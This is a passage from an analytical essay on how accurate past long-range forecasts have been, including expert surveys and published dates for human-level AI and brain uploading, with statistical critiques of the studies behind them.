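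In 1964, the science panel was far more doubtful about educating people by recording information directly on the brain. Its median estimate was 2600, although a quarter of the members gave the idea an even chance by 1997. This is a different task from copying a whole mind out of a brain, but both require a detailed understanding of how brains store knowledge.

In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short look back published by RAND, Bauman (2020) counted artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation among the successful predictions, and control of gravity and of ageing among the failures. The space forecasts in Gordon and Helmer's sketches, which included a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000, also failed badly.

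Hundreds of Delphi studies followed, according to a critical review that RAND itself published. Firschein (1973) reported one in which AI experts gave dates for prototypes and commercial versions of future AI products. Few researchers have gone back to check the results. In 2011, Rick Parente and Janet Anderson-Parente checked a 1981 study of mental health care, in which experts had predicted that nine developments would happen and nine others would not. Kott and Perconti report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) that 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right.

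Getting 13 out of 18 predictions right is a respectable result, but the sample is very small. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, and the true accuracy of such forecasts could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 88%. Half of the predictions were also that something would not happen, which is often easier to get right.

### Hundreds of forecasts under one rule

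Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a much larger sample of 300 technology forecasts that their consultancy had checked for the US Department of Defense. They counted a forecast as successful if it missed the date of the event by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

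By this rule, 38–39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range ones did. Fye and colleagues examined nine features, of which only the forecaster's method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. They removed the few forecasts with horizons above twenty years as outliers, so their results provide little evidence about forecasts like Pearson's.

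Open Philanthropy then paid the same consultancy to study longer horizons. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers 769 forecasts from 16 documents, all made at least ten years ahead. Their subjects were population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources, as well as technology. Mullins's team could check 435 of the forecasts, of which 152 (35%) had succeeded.

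To score vague forecasts consistently, the team gave common words fixed meanings. "Few" meant three, for example, and "significant" growth meant more than 15%. It treated "likely" as a prediction that something would happen, and excluded anything described only as "possible". By these rules, Pearson's remark that a conscious computer was possible before 2020 would not count as a forecast, but his expectation about downloading minds by 2050 would. That forecast would be judged correct if the first upload came between mid-2036 and mid-2063.

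Mullins concluded that every forecasting method did better than a random guess, which she calculated would succeed 21% of the time. Her test does not support this for expert opinion, because she tested whether methods were significantly worse than guessing, and a method can pass such a test without being better. In the sample she tested, expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time, slightly less often than the guess.

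Her finding that long-range forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early also needs care, because she could measure an error in years only for forecasts of events that had happened, 236 of the 423 in her main analysis. If someone predicted in 1964 that an event would happen by 1990 and it still had not happened in 2018, the forecast was at least 28 years too early, but it is not included in the average. The most over-optimistic forecasts are therefore the most likely to be missing.

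### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, reported the most favourable result. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000. The works ranged from a report for a defence think tank to an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists marked the forecasts from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true", and the average mark was 0.76.

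Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if a working system existed anywhere in the technologically developed world by 2020. The system could be a tested prototype, a product on sale or equipment in experimental use. They chose this rule to judge the technology separately from politics, and because armies may not buy a weapon until they need it. The rule is reasonable for that purpose, but much easier to satisfy than Fye and colleagues' rule. If someone predicted a drone with a laser for marking targets by 2020, and one flew the year after the prediction, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the drone came much too early.

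Kott and Perconti's selection also helped the score. They left out statements too vague to mark and removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", so a forecaster who had only called something possible could receive full credit for predicting it. All ten markers worked for the army and could see only public sources. They finished by July 2018, about two years before the date in the forecasts. The score could have risen if more of the predicted technologies arrived in those two years, or fallen if a weapon appeared that had been forecast not to exist.

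Kott and Perconti name another weakness, which all of these studies share. None counted the important technologies that the forecasters failed to mention. The 1964 automation panel's list, for instance, includes newspapers printed in the home by facsimile but not the personal computer.

Kott and Perconti again put accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition, in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), a paper for the NATO Defense College. More generous definitions give the higher figures. In 2018 they had counted 81% of the forecasts as at least half true, and 89% as pointing to a promising area of research. By the last standard, Pearson's forecast about downloading is already correct, since many laboratories are working on brain emulation.

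### Differences by field, method and horizon

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations from one book | Up to 33 | A panel judged it good and timely | Under 50% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 on mental health care | 30 | It happened, or did not, as predicted | 72% |
| Fye and colleagues, longer forecasts | Part of a set of 300 on technology | 11–20 | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
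| Mullins | 435 on many subjects | 10 or more | Within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on ground warfare | 20–29 | A working system existed by 2020 | 76% |

Three of the studies found that forecasts about computing and information were more accurate than others. Albright found a gap of at least 30 percentage points. Kott and Perconti's graders gave an average of 0.87 to forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, and 0.65 to those about weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues also found computers and robots easier to forecast, but said their data did not explain why.

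The successful computing forecasts were mostly about machines storing, sending and processing more information, as they had done for years. Pearson was also predicting what computers would do, but the AI entries in his BT timeline required machines to do things that nobody yet knew how to program, and every one that can be dated came true late. Uploading also depends on neuroscience and on preparing brain tissue, so only part of it resembles computing, where forecasts have a good record.

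Space forecasts show that a forecast's field alone explains little about its accuracy. RAND's panel wrongly expected a lunar base within about twenty years, but NASA's *Outlook for Space*, from the 1970s, had one of the best records in Mullins's collection, with 19 successes out of 28. NASA's forecasters extended measured trends in technology, while RAND's panel predicted missions that governments later chose not to fund.

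In Mullins's figures, forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded most often, at 48%, compared with 38% for computer models, 30% for scenarios and 16% for experts. For example, Gordon and Helmer's panel expected world population growth to slow quickly and forecast 5.1 billion people in 2000. Extending growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have given about 6.4 billion, which is closer to the actual figure of 6.1 billion.

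The comparison is less reliable than the percentages suggest, because almost all of the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's report. Mullins was in effect comparing one ambitious study of brain links and lunar bases with UN projections of city populations, so she could not separate the effect of the method from that of the subject. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization also used numerical trends for *Agriculture: Toward 2000*, but only two of the ten forecasts taken from it succeeded.

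She also cites earlier research in support of forecasting from trends. Robert Carbone and colleagues found that experts who adjusted a numerical forecast usually made it worse. J. Scott Armstrong found that forecasts groups reached together were less accurate than an average of separate opinions, which is an argument for keeping participants in a Delphi study anonymous.

**Horizon.** Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than half beyond ten years, whereas Mullins found no significant difference between forecasts for ten years, for 11 to 20 years and for longer. Her rule hides much of any decline. The permitted error grows with the horizon, so a ten-year forecast has to be right within three years, while a thirty-year forecast may be nine years out. A random guess also becomes more likely to succeed:

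| Years ahead | Forecasts that succeeded | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 | 33% | About 17% |
| More than 20 | 36% | About 31% |

The last column uses a guesser's chances of success, which Mullins calculated for each horizon, averaged with equal weight within each band. At ten years, the forecasters succeeded nearly three times as often as a guesser would. Beyond twenty years, they did only slightly better than a guesser. Mullins made the artificial assumption that every event will happen within 59 years, but the comparison suggests that skill declined at longer horizons.

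### What the studies cannot show

In a 2019 essay for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where he worked, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed most of these studies to learn whether the organisation could rely on forecasts when choosing what to fund. He concluded that the studies could not tell him much. Few of the original forecasters had written precisely enough for anyone to judge them, and they rarely gave probabilities, so nobody could check their calibration. Researchers usually had no simple forecasting method to compare them with, which made it hard to tell good forecasting from easy questions. The forecasters also had little to gain from being right decades later.

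He had commissioned Mullins's study to avoid these problems, but the Open Philanthropy essay describes the study's results as "difficult to learn from" for some of the same reasons.

Mullins's team rejected only eight of the 769 forecasts as too vague, which at first seems to contradict him, but the team supplied much of the missing precision through its list of definitions. It accepted more than 300 forecasts that it then could not check, and 41% of the forecasts it did check needed at least moderate interpretation. Open Philanthropy had also picked the source documents partly for their rigour, so ordinary forecasts are probably vaguer.

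Muehlhauser's objection about probabilities is harder to answer. Distinguishing overconfident forecasters from well-calibrated ones in any of the studies in the table requires guessing how likely they thought each event was, as it does with Pearson's "will".

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for long studies of expert judgement, and his colleagues published a rare study of how long-range forecasts turned out in 2023. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists had estimated how likely countries were to acquire nuclear weapons or see their borders change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. As the forecast period lengthened, accuracy also fell faster on borders, where specialists had shown no advantage over shorter periods.

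The study shows that some kinds of expertise can still improve forecasts 25 years ahead, and that an expert's short-range record helps in judging which kinds. It is less useful for judging forecasts of inventions, because Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, such as borders, for which a prediction of no change is usually right. Uploading would be a large change, and nobody has a short-range record of predicting it.

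Muehlhauser also looked at Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, where the best forecasters answered questions at different times before they closed. A discussion of his essay *How feasible is long range forecasting* presents the results at about 125 and 375 days as compatible with accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer periods. Applying this to a 45-year forecast means extrapolating to a period more than forty times as long as 375 days. A former prediction-market trader replied that the general question has no answer, because predictability depends entirely on the subject.

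### A base rate for 2050

A base rate is how often similar things have happened before, and it gives a forecaster a starting point. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about brains or computers and has only Mullins's results. Of the 423 forecasts in her main analysis, 236 had come true by the time she checked. For most methods the median error was close to zero, so roughly half of the 236 had come true by their predicted dates. That is about 118 of the 423, so the forecaster would start with a 28% chance of uploading by 2050.

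But most of those 423 forecasts concerned matters such as population and economic growth. A closer match would be other radical technologies that experts expected decades ahead. Gordon and Helmer list the forecasts from their other panels that might matter to weapons designers, with a median date for each. Seven of the dates were at least twenty years away in 1964 and have now passed:

- Controlled nuclear fusion as a source of power (1986)
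- Limited control of regional weather (1990)
- General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases (1994)
- Commercial transport around the world by rocket (2000)
- Higher intelligence through a link between brain and computer (2010 or 2020)
- Intelligent animals bred for simple work (2020)
- International agreements that use the wealth from automation to guarantee everyone an economic minimum (2024)

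On a plain reading, none of the seven had fully happened by late 2026. Each median was the date by which a typical panel member thought the event had an even chance of happening, so three or four should have happened if the panels were well calibrated. If the seven were also independent, the chance of none happening would be 1 in 128. They were not fully independent, because the same optimism about technology probably affected all the forecasts.

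A success rate of zero would imply that uploading by 2050 is impossible, which is too strong a conclusion from seven cases. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

(0 + 1) / (7 + 2) = 11%

The available comparison sets give very different starting points:

| Comparison set | Starting chance for 2050 |
|---|---|
| Military technology, all forecasts | 76% |
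| Military technology, weapons, vehicles and armour only | 65% |
| Mullins's technology forecasts, within 30% of the horizon | 37% |
| All of Mullins's forecasts, true by the date | About 28% |
| Technology forecasts for 11–20 years ahead, Fye and colleagues | 14% |
| Seven distant forecasts from 1964 | 11% |

One reason to use Kott and Perconti's results is that Pearson said uploading would be feasible for the rich, which is close to their test of one working system. However, many of the forecasts they assessed were for improved versions of existing weapons, which armies had both the money and a reason to build. The seven forecasts from 1964 are more like uploading in how much unfinished science they required, but the sample is so small that one disputed judgement, counting today's brain implants as a success, would double the estimate from 11% to 22%.

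Better evidence about the technology does not remove the problem of different starting estimates. Suppose two people agree that recent progress in mapping brains is twice as likely if uploading will arrive by 2050 as if it will not. If one had put the chance of uploading by 2050 at 11% and the other at 76%, they should now put it at 20% and 86%. To raise the first person's estimate from 11% to 76%, the evidence would have to be about 25 times as likely if uploading will arrive by 2050 as if it will not.

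## Patterns in published dates for AI and uploading

Most published dates for human-level AI and for uploading are still in the future, so nobody can yet calculate how often they are right. The dates can still show how much forecasters agree, whether predictions get later as the years pass, and whether they depend on something irrelevant, such as the forecaster's age.

Public predictions of when human-level AI will arrive differ by a century or so, according to AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, so many of them must be wrong by decades. For example, if one person predicts 2030 and another predicts 2080, at least one is wrong by 25 years or more. The range of predictions could still be a fair guide to what is likely. Agreement among forecasters would be weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, because forecasters read each other's work.

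### A date within one's own lifetime

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Some of her male colleagues hoped to become immortal by downloading their brains. According to Rodney Brooks, who described the talk in his book *Flesh and Machines*, she found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted uploading, and plotted the dates they gave against the years in which they would turn seventy. The two matched for every person. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

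In 2007, Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired magazine, turned this pattern into a law and named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Garreau thought that people also expected other promising technologies within their own lifetimes. *The Maes-Garreau Point* defines the point as the latest date on which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. The law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall on or before that date. Kelly thought this was partly because of hope and partly because people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they place whatever they can imagine before it.

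Kelly's law is weaker than the pattern Maes reported. It requires only that forecasters expect the technology before they die, whereas Maes's colleagues gave dates near the end of a normal lifespan. Kelly's own chart of singularity predictions barely supports the law. Even assuming that everyone lives to 100, only about half of the dates fell within the forecaster's lifetime.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the stronger version on predictions of human-level AI. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates were spread evenly over the thirty years before death and the thirty years after, about 17% would fall in that band by chance. Sotala had earlier found that 31 of 65 predictions met Kelly's weaker condition, assuming every forecaster lived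 to 80.

In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same data, there is almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI. If people based their predictions on when they expected to die, older forecasters would predict shorter waits.

None of these tests covers predictions of uploading, which Maes plotted. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the difference could matter, because uploading might save the forecaster's life and human-level AI by itself would not. Wishful thinking could therefore affect uploading dates more strongly.

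Pearson's date does not fit the pattern Maes described. If he was 21 or 22 when he graduated in 1981, he was born around 1960 and would turn seventy in about 2030 and ninety in about 2050. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045. Both men could have hoped to live that long, and Kurzweil expected medicine to lengthen lives rapidly, but both dates fall beyond an average lifespan.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

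Armstrong and Sotala's data came from the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Two of its researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. Some predictions were for AI slightly less or much more capable than human-level AI, and he used their dates unchanged.

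These rules affect the results. A person who says AI will come "in about 100 years" probably means much the same as one who says "within about 100 years", but a scorer who treats the second phrase as a range will put the two predictions fifty years apart. AI Impacts used a different rule, recording the earliest year by which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not. It also removed duplicates, survey results and other doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions. The median date was 2037 under its rule and 2030 under Armstrong's.

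Armstrong and Sotala found that AI predictions often differed by fifty years. The most common predicted dates, about a third of the total, were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. One popular explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant but too far away for anyone to prove the forecaster wrong before retirement. The data cannot confirm this motive, because any large set of guesses has a most common value, and someone who honestly expects AI in twenty years will give the same date as someone protecting a reputation.

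### The spreadsheet error

The best-known claim in Armstrong and Sotala's paper was that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. Of the 62 expert predictions, 34% put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the 33 non-expert predictions. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that expertise added nothing.

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that the comparison rested on a mistake. The published spreadsheet had no column that recorded who was an expert. Another column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of its eight possible entries. 62 predictions had that label and 33 did not, the same numbers as the supposed experts and non-experts. Sotala thought the label must have been mistaken for expert status, and both authors accepted the correction.

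"Expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who gave a model or an argument therefore ended up among the non-experts. For example, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was counted as a non-expert and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert. Five people, including Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks, appeared in both groups because they had made more than one prediction.

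Grace did not have time to classify everyone and repeat the original test, but she had already divided the forecasters by field, and Armstrong used her groups to redraw his chart. AGI researchers are those who work specifically on artificial general intelligence. The last column gives the medians AI Impacts calculated for predictions made since 2000, with the number of predictions in brackets.

| Group | Put AI 10–25 years away | Put AI more than 75 years away | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
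|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 (13) |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 (16) |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | About 2030 (6) |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 (6) |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% | 2042 (41) |

The groups differ a great deal, so the claim that experts and others predict alike no longer holds. Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "others", though he called the data "incredibly sparse". The findings of wide disagreement and on the Maes-Garreau law still hold, since neither depends on who counts as an expert. The table cannot show which group is right.

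### Old predictions that failed

Armstrong and Sotala also compared the whole collection with 15 predictions whose dates had passed without human-level AI. The time between making a prediction and the date predicted looked similar in both groups, so they inferred that newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this does not follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010, three of the ten-year predictions have failed, but only two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. The failures skew toward short predictions, although people's habits never changed. If the failures in a real collection look like the whole collection, the newer predictions must differ from the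 older ones.

AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 had similar waiting times, with differences small enough to be due to chance. The six predictions made before 1980 were more optimistic. All six had waiting times shorter than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance about one time in 64.

The early predictions look optimistic partly because the collection leaves out sceptics who gave no date. Armstrong pointed out in an earlier post, *AI timeline predictions*, that before the 1990s nobody in the data predicted a wait of more than fifty years. Early sceptics tended to say that AI was impossible, while later ones were more likely to say that it would take a century or two.

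### Who publishes a date

People who publish dates are a self-selected group. Someone who expects AI soon is more likely to make a career of it, so AI researchers may be more optimistic than equally well-informed people who chose other work. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* uses the gap of about two decades between the dates predicted by AGI researchers and by other AI researchers as a rough upper limit on this effect. The gap between AI researchers and everyone else is several decades more. Some or all of either gap could arise because people who work on a problem know better how close it is to a solution.

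AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why people who expect AI soon would publish their predictions more often than equally informed people who expect it later. People prefer to state opinions that will surprise others. A machine due in ten years is more alarming than one due in a hundred, so people who expect it soon write more books about it, and publishers are more willing to publish them. If ten authors each write a book about 2050, those who expect AI before then will mention it, but those who expect it later may have no reason to.

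People who collect predictions can add to the problem. An early version of the MIRI data included Kurzweil's side of his bet with Mitch Kapor about the Turing test, but not Kapor's. It also drew on a question that asked people whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. It recorded the answers of those who chose "within 70 years" as predictions of 70 years and left out the other answers.

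AI Impacts estimated the size of these publication effects by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people, who respond even if they have nothing exciting to say. The median dates from the statements were less than a decade earlier than those from the surveys.

Newspapers make a further selection from the dates that forecasters publish. In May 2005 Pearson gave several dates for downloading, but the Bangladeshi headline about death becoming a thing of the past included only the earliest, 2050. A researcher who collected predictions from headlines would probably miss the later ones. A neuroscientist who thought downloading impossible would have had no date to put in a headline.

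### Always twenty years away

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Platt's law, a version from the 1980s named after Charles Platt, puts it thirty years away. In 2021 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used Platt's law in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* to criticise Ajeya Cotra's forecast for Open Philanthropy. Cotra had estimated how much computation it would take to train a machine with human abilities, partly by comparison with the brain, and when developers could afford it. Her median date in 2020 was about 2052, which was 32 years away. Yudkowsky suspected that because the model had so many adjustable numbers, it had produced the date that always sounds reasonable.

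Holden Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the resemblance to past forecasts did little to undermine the report. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes how Matthew Barnett then tested Platt's law on AI Impacts' data. A trend line through all the predictions fitted the law badly, but the fit improved after he removed every date beyond 2100, which left a median wait of 25 years. Barnett admitted that this cut was arbitrary, and removing the latest dates was bound to shorten the median wait.

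The waiting times in these data seem to have changed little over the years. Their correlation with the year of the prediction is only 0.13, although most of the predictions come from a period of about twenty years. But a constant wait doesn't prove that forecasters ignore the evidence, because someone who thinks a breakthrough is equally likely in any year will always put the median the same distance ahead, like the forecaster who said in both 2005 and 2026 that uploading was 45 years away.

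Recent forecasts do not fit the joke. In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040, which was 18 years away. Two years earlier, her median had been 32 years away. By early 2026, most forecasts in the debate ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The article attributes Cotra's error mainly to her assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the later estimate was about 200%. She had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. When John Crox put newer figures into a later version of the model, it gave 2030.

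The selection effects suggest that published dates tend to be too early, so a careful reader in 2020 might have added ten years to Cotra's estimate. That would have made the error worse, because the estimate was already about twenty years too late by the standards of the 2026 debate.

The shift has not been steady. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes how expected dates moved closer early that year, after OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. In the second half of the year, many forecasters moved their dates later than they had been before those models appeared. For example, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calculated that AI systems would take about four more years to reach 80%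 reliability on month-long tasks if the current trend continued. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

These swings show that forecasters react to news, but not that they react by the right amount. Forecasts of an event within the next year also weaken the accusation that forecasters choose dates after their own retirement to avoid answering for them.

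Pearson predicted in 2005 that machines would be as smart as people in about ten years. He made the same prediction in 2015, which moved his expected date back by about a decade.

### Dates for uploading

No comparable collection exists for uploading now that Maes's data are lost. The few dated forecasts already described make a very small substitute:

| Forecast | Published | Date | Years ahead |
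|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson, for the rich | 2005 | 2050 | 45 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | About 2045 | 40 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, human emulation | 2008 | Before mid-century | About 40 |
| Sandberg's model, median | 2014 | 2064 | 50 |
| Schons, human emulation | 2026 | Late 2040s | Just over 20 |

Most of these forecasts stay near the middle of the century, so the predicted wait is getting shorter. Schons's central date is close to the dates forecast in 2005, although his margin of error reaches the 2090s. If forecasters always put uploading 45 years away, those writing in 2026 would name dates around 2071.

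Five forecasts are too few to establish a pattern, and they do not all concern the same event. Pearson and Kurzweil predicted the uploading of a particular person's mind, while Schons expects the emulation of a generic human brain. The forecasts are also not independent, since Sandberg contributed to two of them and people who write about emulation know the earlier work.

Armstrong and Sotala gave one reason to trust dates for uploading more than dates for AI. They distinguished "grind", which is progress that takes a lot of money and ordinary work, from "insight", which needs a new idea. People can often estimate how long grind will take. Insight is harder to predict, and mathematicians, for example, rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Armstrong and Sotala thought brain emulation was one of the few routes to AI whose supporters had argued convincingly that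 it needed only grind.

That argument is good for slicing and imaging brains, where costs and speeds can be measured. It is weaker for inferring from a dead brain how each connection behaved in life, because nobody has shown how to do this even for the roundworm. If that step needs a new idea, the dates in the table are no more trustworthy than those for AI.

The table also includes only people who thought it worth predicting a date for uploading. In 1964, Gordon and Helmer asked a whole panel a related question about when information would be recorded directly on the brain. Sceptics had to answer too, and the median was the year 2600.

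## Surveys of experts and forecasting platforms

Surveys include people who would never have published a date, such as those who think an event is far off or impossible. Recent surveys and forecasting platforms give dates of about 2073 and 2125 for the first emulation of a human brain. Their dates for human-level AI range from about 2030 to 2098, depending on who answers and how the question defines it. In several recent cases where forecasts of AI progress could be checked, progress came sooner than experts had expected.

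### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked neuroscientists how brains store long-term memories and when anyone would emulate a whole brain. Between August and October 2024 they wrote to 305 people who had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and to 4,125 people listed in the abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Those who finished received a $75 gift card in the first group and $20 in the second.

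Among people whose addresses worked, 12.1% of engram researchers and 7.3% of the conference group responded. Of the 312 respondents, 230 finished the survey.

The survey defined an emulation as a digital version of a brain that copies its internal chain of cause and effect so closely that its behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's. This is a demanding definition, and closer to Pearson's prediction than the generic brain that Schons expects in the late 2040s, because a copy that lacked the original's memories would give itself away. Respondents named the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that at least one such emulation would exist. The medians were:

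| Species | 10% confident by | 50% confident by | 90% confident by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The typical respondent therefore gave human emulation less than a 10% chance by 2050.

The human dates are less precise than they look because respondents chose from a list that ran in ten-year steps from 2025 to 2095, followed by 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". Anyone whose real answer was between about 2110 and 2137 would have rounded it to 2125.

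Respondents also estimated the probability that an emulation could ever, in theory, be made from a preserved brain. The question assumed a perfect result from aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue with chemicals and then stores it at very low temperature. The median estimate was 40% if researchers had activity recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they had also recorded the same animal's brain cells.

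Individual answers varied widely. On the easier question of whether a preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some memories, the median was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, with few near the median itself. Engram researchers gave a lower median than the conference group (30% against 50%), though with only 33 of them the difference could be due to chance. Respondents also tended to assume that their colleagues agreed with them, as their own estimates correlated strongly (0.76) with their guesses about everyone else's.

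The answers are also not fully consistent. The median date by which respondents were 90% confident of a human emulation was 2200, but their median probability that one could be made, even in theory, from a complete structural map and recordings of the same brain was only 62%. Some respondents may have had another method in mind, and the two medians may come from different people. But some had probably not compared their answers, and a few described theirs in comments as "wild speculation".

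All three researchers have a stake in the subject. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, and biostasis means preserving people in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*, and he and McKenzie have co-written a paper on brain preservation as a bridge to future medicine. The late date for human emulation is only weak evidence against bias. It disappoints people who hope to be uploaded soon, but it does little harm to someone who sells or promotes preservation, because if emulation is possible but a century away, a person who wants it has to be preserved first.

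The way participants were recruited partly addresses this concern. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so preservation enthusiasts had no special reason to reply.

### Emulation on Metaculus

Metaculus users expect human brain emulation about fifty years earlier than the neuroscientists do. In a copy from October 2025, Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital* (2016) shows, beside its own question, a combined median of November 2073 from 173 forecasters, with a range from January 2042 to 2207. On Metaculus, such a range normally covers the middle half of the probability. If it does here, users gave emulation at least a one-in-four chance by 2050, while the typical neuroscientist gave it less than one in ten.

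One likely reason is that Metaculus users expect AI to come first. They gave a 1% chance that emulation would be the first route to human-level AI, and a 1% chance that mind uploading would come before artificial general intelligence (AGI). If machines can do research by the 2030s, they will have decades to work on brains before 2073. Pearson expected the same order of events and a similar gap. The neuroscientists' survey had no question about AI, so it is unclear how many of them took its help into account.

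Metaculus users also estimated what an emulation would cost to run. Their median was $7,620 for an hour of the emulated person's time, or about $67 million a year, which would fit Pearson's condition that only the rich could afford it. They gave a range of $138 to $381,000 an hour.

These numbers come from few people. Metaculus also asked how many people would be uploaded in the busiest five years before 2100, if emulation works by then. The median rose from 74,900 to 93,700 between two copies of the site made less than two weeks apart, although the number of forecasters stayed at 52. Nobody will score the main question for a very long time, so forecasters have less to lose from a careless answer than on a question about next year.

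### Human-level AI, from 1972 to 2026

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, ran one of the first polls on machine intelligence in 1972. He asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take computers to show intelligence at an adult human level, and gave them a few fixed time spans to choose from. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022.

In 2005, the year of Pearson's Observer interview, William Bainbridge reported a survey of 26 people who had contributed to reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. He asked when the knowledge and computing power would exist to build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain. The median answer was 2085, according to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*, seventy years after the 2015 date in Pearson's boldest forecast. Few of the 26 worked on AI. The group included a director at the US National Science Foundation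 and someone from a defence agency, so its members were well informed about technology in general but not especially about AI.

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 people for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025, first published in 2016). Most had attended conferences on AI or its theory, and 29 were among the hundred most cited AI researchers. Respondents estimated when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Their median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance and 2040 for a 50% chance.

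AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys, which began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 editions. The 2023 survey drew responses from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines being able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and assume that science continued without major disruption. They estimated when such machines would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted them. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance that they would be feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

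The previous edition, fourteen months earlier, had put the 50% date at 2060. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two. Yet the same surveys asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, and the dates for those moved earlier by only one year on average. The year's news seems to have changed researchers' view of the distant goal much more than of the steps towards it.

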